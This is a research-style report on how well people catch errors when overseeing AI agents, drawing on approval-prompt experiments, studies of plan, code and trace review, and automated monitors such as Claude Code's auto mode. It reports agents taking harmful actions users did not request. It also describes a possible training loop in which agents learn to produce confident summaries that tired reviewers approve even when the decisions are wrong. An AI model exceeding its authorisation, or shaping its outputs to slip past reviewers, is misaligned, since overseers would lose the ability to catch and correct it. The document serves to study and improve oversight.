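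Bainbridge pointed out a deeper difficulty with monitoring, which she called "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check them. If the rules for a decision are fully specified, the computer can apply them faster and to more factors than anyone could follow, so the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

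Her argument raises a problem for a proposal that sends people only the knowledge-based steps. She wrote that designers who automate whatever they can will leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The refund clerk would lose touch with ordinary claims and would mostly practise judging the agent's answers rather than working out what to do.

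Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill, and reports from developers who feel distant from the code they have to review. Beginners who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the knowledge needed to correct it.

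Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor reviewing could make agents harder to review. Suppose a company uses clerks' approvals as a sign of success when it trains its refund agent. Tired clerks approve confident, easily skimmed summaries more readily, so training would teach the agent to write such summaries, whether or not the decisions behind them were right. The next group of clerks would then find errors harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues infer from known effects that this loop could occur, but they don't claim to have observed it.

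The argument that reviewers of agents decline over the long term is stronger than the evidence for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to do their own work. An essay writer who relies on a chatbot may lose practice at writing, but this does not tell us how fast a full-time reviewer's catch rate falls. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out.

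Both papers recommend regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The refund clerks, for example, could handle a few complete claims each week, including ordinary ones, with the agent switched off. Bainbridge expected operators of the most successful automated systems to need this training most, because they rarely have to intervene.

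## How well do people catch errors when approving an agent's routine actions?

People catch few errors when they approve an agent's routine actions one after another. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. In two smaller, independent experiments, reviewers caught 45% and 60% of the bad requests, but more than a third of the requests were bad, far more than a reviewer would meet in ordinary work.

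### One dangerous command per session

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Most of these requests are for ordinary actions, such as running a project's tests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

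The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

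With this many testers, chance explains little of the result, but the setting may explain some of it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Older research on browser warnings suggests that having something to lose matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging into a bank's website. Overall, 53% ignored it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers might likewise refuse dangerous commands more often on their own projects, although with an effect of that size they would still do far worse than auto mode.

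Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Part of the fall could be due to differences between sessions that run past 50 prompts and shorter ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was announcing that auto mode would replace approval prompts as the default. The test suited auto mode, because the commands were clearly dangerous and auto mode was built to block destructive actions.

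### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't necessarily mean people are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful person should approve them.

We can infer almost nothing from the approval rate about what share of dangerous requests users catch. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, and someone who never read the requests would approve 100%. Real users approve fewer than either, presumably because they also refuse harmless commands they don't want. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but plans may need changing more often than commands.

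Users' permission settings are better evidence that many have stopped checking what the agent does. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, for example by letting any Python program run. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

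In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code as among the rest (61% against 67%). It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who didn't (70% against 43%). These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

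*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. A refund clerk with a queue of customers is also under pressure to hurry.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4% did.

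Both percentages exclude sessions that the monitoring did not flag. If the monitoring flags harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode figure will be lower even if the same number of harmful actions got through. Users also chose whether to use auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have had different habits and given their agents different work. In manual mode, a harmful command could have run under one of the user's own broad rules without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using the product, and doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions when they read the request.

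### Independent experiments

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

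Only 12% of participants refused to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly about the user's travels. An unrequested phone call does little harm and some users might welcome it, so not everyone who approved the call made an error.

A second group of 44 people saw only ten of the 18 prompts, because a language model let the other eight actions through. The ten included all seven actions that went too far, so bad requests made up 70% of this group's prompts, against 39% for the first group. Yet the second group blocked a slightly smaller share of them (53.9%), so cutting out harmless prompts did not make people noticeably better at judging the rest. Yan's experiment is a weak test of whether fewer prompts would help in a long working day, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone and bad requests were common in both groups.

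In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed. In one case, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

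People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions with a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. People who saw a fourth version, which arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action, approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but the drop from the first to the fourth is large.

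People took longer to answer the better prompts, with the median decision time rising from 16 seconds for the conventional prompt to 33 seconds for the fourth version. They also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests (86%, down from 92%). A reviewer with hundreds of prompts to answer might not keep spending that long on each one.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate |
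|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught the smallest share of errors, even though the errors they were shown were the easiest to recognise. This fits the research on rare targets, although the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

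Interrupting people helps if they can then check the problem quickly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly turned against them. Of those who saw a fixed notice, 8.6% sensed that something was wrong, compared with 25.0% of those who got alerts during the task. Alerts raised the rate from 10% to 50% in a task where people could easily check a search result, but only from 8% to 15% in one where they had to check a travel itinerary.

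### What happens when warnings repeat

Computer security researchers studied the same problem for years before agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reviews this work. In one experiment from 2013, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change at once. The design and result are both close to Anthropic's. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues then varied how often the box appeared. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change to about a third.

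Vance and colleagues also measured the decline over longer periods. Brain scans and eye tracking showed that people's attention to warnings fell over a five-day working week and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*, only 55% of those who saw an unchanging warning still behaved safely, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing appearance. A break or a new warning design might therefore help a tired approver, but neither would give them more information about the command.

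People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use and found that people clicked through 9% to 23% of those about malware and phishing. Nearly all of the malware and phishing warnings were correct. Warnings about a website's security certificate often had a harmless cause, and Google Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of them. Design mattered too, since Firefox users clicked through only 33.0% of them.

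Approval prompts are more like the certificate warnings. When an agent asks permission for every command, its user learns that a prompt rarely means trouble. Prompting only when something looks wrong might keep people's attention.

### When the command looks harmless

Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

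Automatic checks have the same weakness if they read only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another.

One study used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, 62.7% still did, but the reviewer was an OpenAI model, so this is not a fair measure of Anthropic's own product. Harm fell to 6.9% when auto mode's check was replaced with one that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and assessed the changes. A reviewer who sees only a command's text,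 whether human or machine, can't reliably tell a harmful command from a harmless one with the same text.

### Does this support moving reviewers elsewhere?

The results agree with half of the proposal. People catch few errors when they approve a stream of routine actions, and software can catch many more. Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's payments is wrong and a clerk must approve each payment. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the clerk would review about 7,400 payments for every error caught. At five seconds per payment, that would take roughly ten hours, or about 28 hours at the late-session catch rate of 5%.

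None of this shows that the clerk would catch more errors in exceptional claims. Anthropic's testers did not review any difficult decisions for comparison. The nearest comparison, from Hossain and colleagues, slightly favours the opposite conclusion. With the prompt that showed consequences, people caught 33 of 40 violations (83%) that they could recognise from the request itself, and 58 of 80 (73%) that required them to connect the request with earlier steps. The numbers are small, but Reason would expect a difference in this direction.

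The experiment also doesn't show whether the testers missed the dangerous command because running commands is routine or because they had just answered dozens of similar prompts. If repetition was the cause, people reviewing a long series of exceptional claims could miss errors in the same way.

Routine steps are also unsafe without a check. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and, in Anthropic's earlier tests, 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A manager who tells the refund agent to "clear the backlog" may not want it to release payments awaiting a fraud check. Deciding whether those words authorise a release takes judgement, even though releasing a payment looks like a skill-based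 step.

New Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People can review those changes more carefully when they aren't mixed in with fifty harmless requests.

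## How well do people catch errors in an agent's plans and finished work?

In most experiments, people catch about 40% to 65% of the errors in an agent's finished work. They catch far fewer of the errors in its plans. The rates for finished work are well above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, but no better than the rates in the smaller experiments with approval prompts. Reviewers may still do more good at steps that need judgement, mainly because errors are more common there.

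### Rejecting a plan and finding its fault

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. These figures are the closest available comparison between a judgement and a routine approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

As with the approval rate for commands, these figures do not reveal the catch rate. Let *f* be the share of plans that contain an error, *c* the catch rate, and *a* the share of sound plans that people reject anyway. If people reject every plan in which they find an error, the rejection rate is

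*r* = *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

Suppose half of all plans contain an error, and users catch 60% of those errors and reject 18% of the sound plans. They will reject 39% of all plans (0.30 flawed + 0.09 sound). Now suppose only one plan in ten contains an error, and users catch 30% of those errors but reject 40% of the sound plans. They will again reject 39% of all plans (0.03 flawed + 0.36 sound), although the catch rate has halved.

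People can reject a sound plan for many reasons. A manager might turn down the refund agent's plan to clear the oldest claims first because they would rather start with the largest, or because they thought of a new requirement while reading. A plan contains many decisions that a user could disagree with, while a request to run a project's tests contains almost none. The 39% shows that users don't approve every plan by habit, but a person can read a plan closely enough to dislike it and still miss its errors.

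*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some developers relied heavily on an agent's plan when they reviewed its finished code. They assumed that the agent had followed the plan, and checking the plan took much less effort than checking the code. Reviewing code this way works only if people recognise a bad plan and the agent carries out a good one correctly.

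### Faulty plans and faulty execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both conditions with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

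Three of the six plans were good and three had faults. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit plans, 81% to 97% of participants trusted each good plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each faulty one. The group with no involvement distrusted faulty plans about as often as good ones, at 14% and 13% on average.

Trusting a faulty plan was sometimes reasonable. He and colleagues counted any plan below the top mark on their five-point scale as faulty, but the plan for paying a credit card bill still gave the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The currency task is a fairer test because its plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always left one out and every run with the original plan failed. Only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted that plan. To see the problem, they had to know that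 the agent took only one action per step.

The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
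| Book flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

People's edits fixed a few of the currency plans but damaged some good ones. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran it unchecked. Checking the agent's actions helped most in the trip task, where the plan was good but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor checking actions made a significant difference, though He and colleagues judged the benefits of checking actions to be more consistent.

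A good plan did not guarantee a correct result either. Of the 717 cases in which the plan had the top mark, 235 (33%) ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those, the agent had filled in a wrong detail, such as a value that didn't match the request. In almost all the others, it had failed to produce a valid action. If the refund agent plans correctly and then enters the wrong account number, a reviewer who sees only the plan can't catch the error.

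The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so current agents would make fewer of these errors. There is less reason to think people have become better at spotting faulty plans. He et al. suggest that participants trusted the plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request, and newer models write more polished plans.

### Code that passes its tests

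*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find silent defects, which are errors that no failed test or error message reveals. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a silent defect, and in two it had an obvious error that made the supplied tests fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

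Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so an employer could not use a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second review.

The rate varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
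|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 8% (1 of 12) |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 25% (3 of 12) |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 33% (4 of 12) |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 45% (5 of 11) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 50% (6 of 12) |
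| Total charges and refunds | Ignores refunds when it should subtract them | 75% (9 of 12) |

This order fits the taxonomy poorly. The defect in the first row is one wrong symbol, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". If a person had written it, it could easily have been a slip. The refund defect looks more like a mistake, because it treats a refund as a cancelled charge. Yet people fixed the apparent mistake nine times out of 12 and the apparent slip only once. With so few people per task, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large.

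One explanation is that the defects differ in how easily they show up. Anyone who enters a charge and an equal refund can see that the balance should be zero. The wrong symbol matters only when one class ends exactly when another begins, so the reviewer has to think to test that case.

Participants who missed a defect had usually checked the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond running the supplied tests. In 23 tasks, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Among these 40 tasks, they recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two other tasks after less targeted checks.

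The largest loss therefore came when people had to work out what might be wrong. A clerk who checks the refund agent's decision on the late heater by rerunning the 30-day calculation will miss the error unless they also ask whether the delivery date matters.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so this doesn't mean that participants who missed the defect would have caught it with five more minutes.

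A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%).

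Learning about their own misses may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Practice could also explain part of the improvement.

### Giving reviewers less to read

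If whole programs are hard to review, reviewers might do better with something shorter. One suggestion is for the model to write an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. A reviewer can then check the assertion without reading the program.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, half of them incorrect. The programmers judged 74% of the correct ones accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both.

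In one example, a function returns the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about the function looks sensible but requires a repeat when an item appears twice in the first list. Programmers in a follow-up study often compared each part of an assertion with the function's written description. This method can miss such an error because every part sounds right.

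Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers made worse judgements with poor explanations than with accurate ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than having no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so newer models might make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may not be easier to spot.

### Following the agent's steps

A reviewer can also look at how the agent reached its result. Many agents produce a trace, a record of their actions that usually includes their stated reasons and sometimes screenshots. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

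*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how traces affect people's ability to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for a web-browsing agent.

The study began with the interface's ordinary trace. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

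The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The specification took the longest to review, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the cited summary.

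People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide an error within a step. The developers who judged finished code by its plan could miss errors in the same way.

In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that combined a specification with links to the evidence, balancing the tasks between the two. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) in each condition. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

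The new interface helped people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The new interface's green tick marks may have contributed, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it.

Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A person reviewing a knowledge-based step may therefore not examine its knowledge-based part. For example, a clerk reviewing an exceptional refund might check the arithmetic but never question the agent's reading of the policy.

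People also disagreed about what counted as an error, which makes catch rates hard to define. One participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that was good enough. In the aquarium task, the three people who noticed that prices changed from day to day each wanted a different calculation.

### When experts disagree

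That difficulty is greatest where no correct answer is available. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) created *TASTE* to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, but first had to establish how well experienced researchers could do it. They recruited ten researchers, each with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

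The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In every pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident in those scores after the discussion. Researchers outside that discussion scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues call this human accuracy, but it measures agreement between researchers, because nobody carried out the research to find out which proposal was better.

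The 77% also comes from pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before any discussion or selection, researchers comparing proposals on the same question agreed with each other 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% among the judgements that researchers then made with strong confidence. Confidence was therefore some guide to agreement here, though it was almost useless for silent defects.

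A language model used transcripts of the discussions to classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A second reader can help with problems like these. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views of a proposal's importance, novelty or practicality.

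If a company's exceptional refunds involve this kind of judgement, two clerks may disagree about a refund without either having made an error. The company would need to decide which refunds it wants approved before it could measure how often its reviewers catch errors. In the heart-sound trial, forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Discussion with a colleague may provide something that trial lacked, because a colleague can point out a misreading and answer questions.

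The best AI model in the original test, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the researchers themselves. With approval prompts, the automatic check did far better than people. The difference supports placing human review by skill, rule and knowledge, since a human reviewer adds more where the automatic alternative is weaker. But the test used the researchers' own preferences as the standard, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

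### What expertise adds

Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, six beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of silent defects, 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, and participants rated their own skill, but the pattern fits the results for nurses and radiologists, who also did better with experience.

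Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects people fixed. In the study by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging whether it had carried out a task correctly. A company choosing someone to review exceptional refunds should therefore prioritize knowledge of refunds over familiarity with the agent.

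Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they may not know when to ask for help. Agents make this gap in awareness more likely because they produce work that their users could not have written. One participant accepted the code after running the tests, explaining, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

Expertise also has limits. Even the advanced programmers left more than four in ten silent defects in place. Baig and colleagues note that their researchers sometimes scored proposals outside their specialism, and recommend organising future studies around narrower areas.

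### Comparing these rates with approval prompts

The studies do not show that reviewers catch a larger share of errors at steps that need more judgement. The table gives the clearest catch rate from each study in which the researchers could identify the errors.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, original currency plan | A plan | 3 of 6 plans | 11% and 20% |
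| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its tests | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions about code | Half | 49% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Answers from web research | Half | 54% |

With ordinary approval prompts, Hossain and colleagues found a rate of 45% and Yan found 60%, which are as high as most of the rates for finished work. Only Anthropic's 13.6% is clearly lower, and several differences prevent a direct comparison.

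The most important difference is how often errors occurred. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session, whereas between a third and a half of the items in the other studies had the relevant kind of error. Given the low-prevalence effect, the testers might have done much better if half of their prompts had been dangerous.

The reviewers' tasks also differed. Anthropic's prompts interrupted testers who were working on something else, and a tester could answer in seconds. The people who judged assertions or web answers had no other task and knew they were looking for errors. Those in the web study typically spent about four minutes on each answer.

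Other differences made the task easier for Anthropic's testers. The dangerous command they saw was easy to recognise, while the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study passed every supplied test. The testers also only had to refuse the command, while Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as caught only if the participant repaired the code. Counting the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix would raise the participants' catch rate from 39% to 45%.

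A fair test would give the same reviewers both routine and difficult steps, with errors equally common in each, but none of these studies did this.

Reviewers could still find more errors per hour at the difficult steps. Suppose one in ten of the refund agent's exceptional decisions is wrong, and a clerk spends eight minutes on each and catches 39% of the errors. The clerk will find an error about every 26 claims, or every three and a half hours. With routine payments, if one in 1,000 is wrong and the clerk catches errors at Anthropic's rate of 13.6%, finding one takes about ten hours. If one payment in ten were wrong, it would take about six minutes at the same catch rate. In this example, reviewing exceptional claims finds more errors per hour because errors are more common there, and the advantage would disappear if the agent became as reliable with those claims as it is with payments.

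## Do other features of a step predict a catch better?

Other features probably predict better than Rasmussen's levels whether a reviewer will catch an error, although no published study appears to have compared them on the same errors. The best candidates are whether the error leaves evidence the reviewer can see and how much work it takes to check. Harm and reversibility show where catching an error matters most, which is *h* in the formula *p* × *h* × *c*, but not how often reviewers will catch it, which is *c*.

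### Visible evidence of failure

Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to testing evidence of failure on its own. They gave different participants correct, silently defective and visibly failing versions of the same programming task. Writing the code required the same thinking each time, so the SRK label stayed the same and only the evidence of failure changed. When the tests failed, a comment also explained what was wrong, and participants readily found these errors, but they fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

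That comparison exaggerates the effect, because participants had to get the tests to pass before moving on but could hand in a silent defect without noticing it.

Some errors are also more obvious than others within a single kind of judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI agents that rate teaching videos, experts checked ratings that contained planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. The task was the same throughout, so the level of thinking can't explain the rise.

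Errors are hardest to see when the work around them is consistent. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that turns professional documents into tasks for AI agents and normally checks each reference analysis by reproducing it independently. The paper also tested simply reading the finished analysis alongside the evidence. This found 57% of the defects that reproduction had found and missed 32% entirely. It found most of the wrong numbers and missing evidence, but missed 16 of 28 defects in which the evidence also supported a different answer, and 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

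The inspection was part of a data-production system, not a test of human reviewers. Its results also fit the taxonomy, since a wrong number often resembles a slip and an unjustified conclusion is usually a mistake. A wrong number contradicts its source, but a conclusion that goes too far may not contradict anything on the page.

Visibility is of limited use in deciding where to place human reviewers, because software can catch many of the most visible errors by itself, such as those that make a test fail.

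### The cost of checking

People tend to skip checks that take a lot of effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that they weigh the effort of working through a problem against what they expect to gain. If so, an AI's explanation should reduce overreliance mainly when it makes checking easier.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when a full check is worthwhile. In its example, a reviewer needs three minutes to look up each of nine lines in a draft, or 27 minutes in all. An error that gets through costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. If *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, and a full check always finds it, then checking every line pays when

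*q* × 600 > 27,

that is, when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. Cheaper checks or costlier errors lower the threshold.

The same paper tested how many errors a Claude model would catch as a reviewer with different numbers of lookups. Each defective draft had one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. A complete check caught both errors that resembled slips, such as transposed digits, and errors that resembled mistakes, such as using the wrong numerator in a ratio. People might tire before the ninth lookup, so they might miss some errors. But where every figure has a source, the number of figures the reviewer looks up may matter more than the kind of error.

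A clerk reviewing the refund agent's work can compare a delivery date with the courier's record in a few seconds. To check whether a customer's illness justifies a late return, the clerk has to reason about the case, because no record settles the question. Knowledge-based steps are often slow to check for this reason, but some, such as the refund total for March, are quick.

### How common errors are

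Because of the low-prevalence effect, the frequency of errors affects *c* as well as *p*.

The taxonomy doesn't take error frequency into account. Copying an account number is skill-based whether the agent gets one number in ten wrong or one in 10,000. If the agent improves, the label will stay the same, but the reviewer's catch rate will probably fall. A company can estimate how often the agent makes errors by thoroughly checking a random sample of its work, although rare errors require a large sample.

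### Seeing the work at the level of the error

A reviewer can't catch an error that isn't shown on the screen. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later tool call. If the refund agent enters the wrong account number after a clerk has approved its plan, the clerk's catch rate for that error is zero, however carefully they read the plan.

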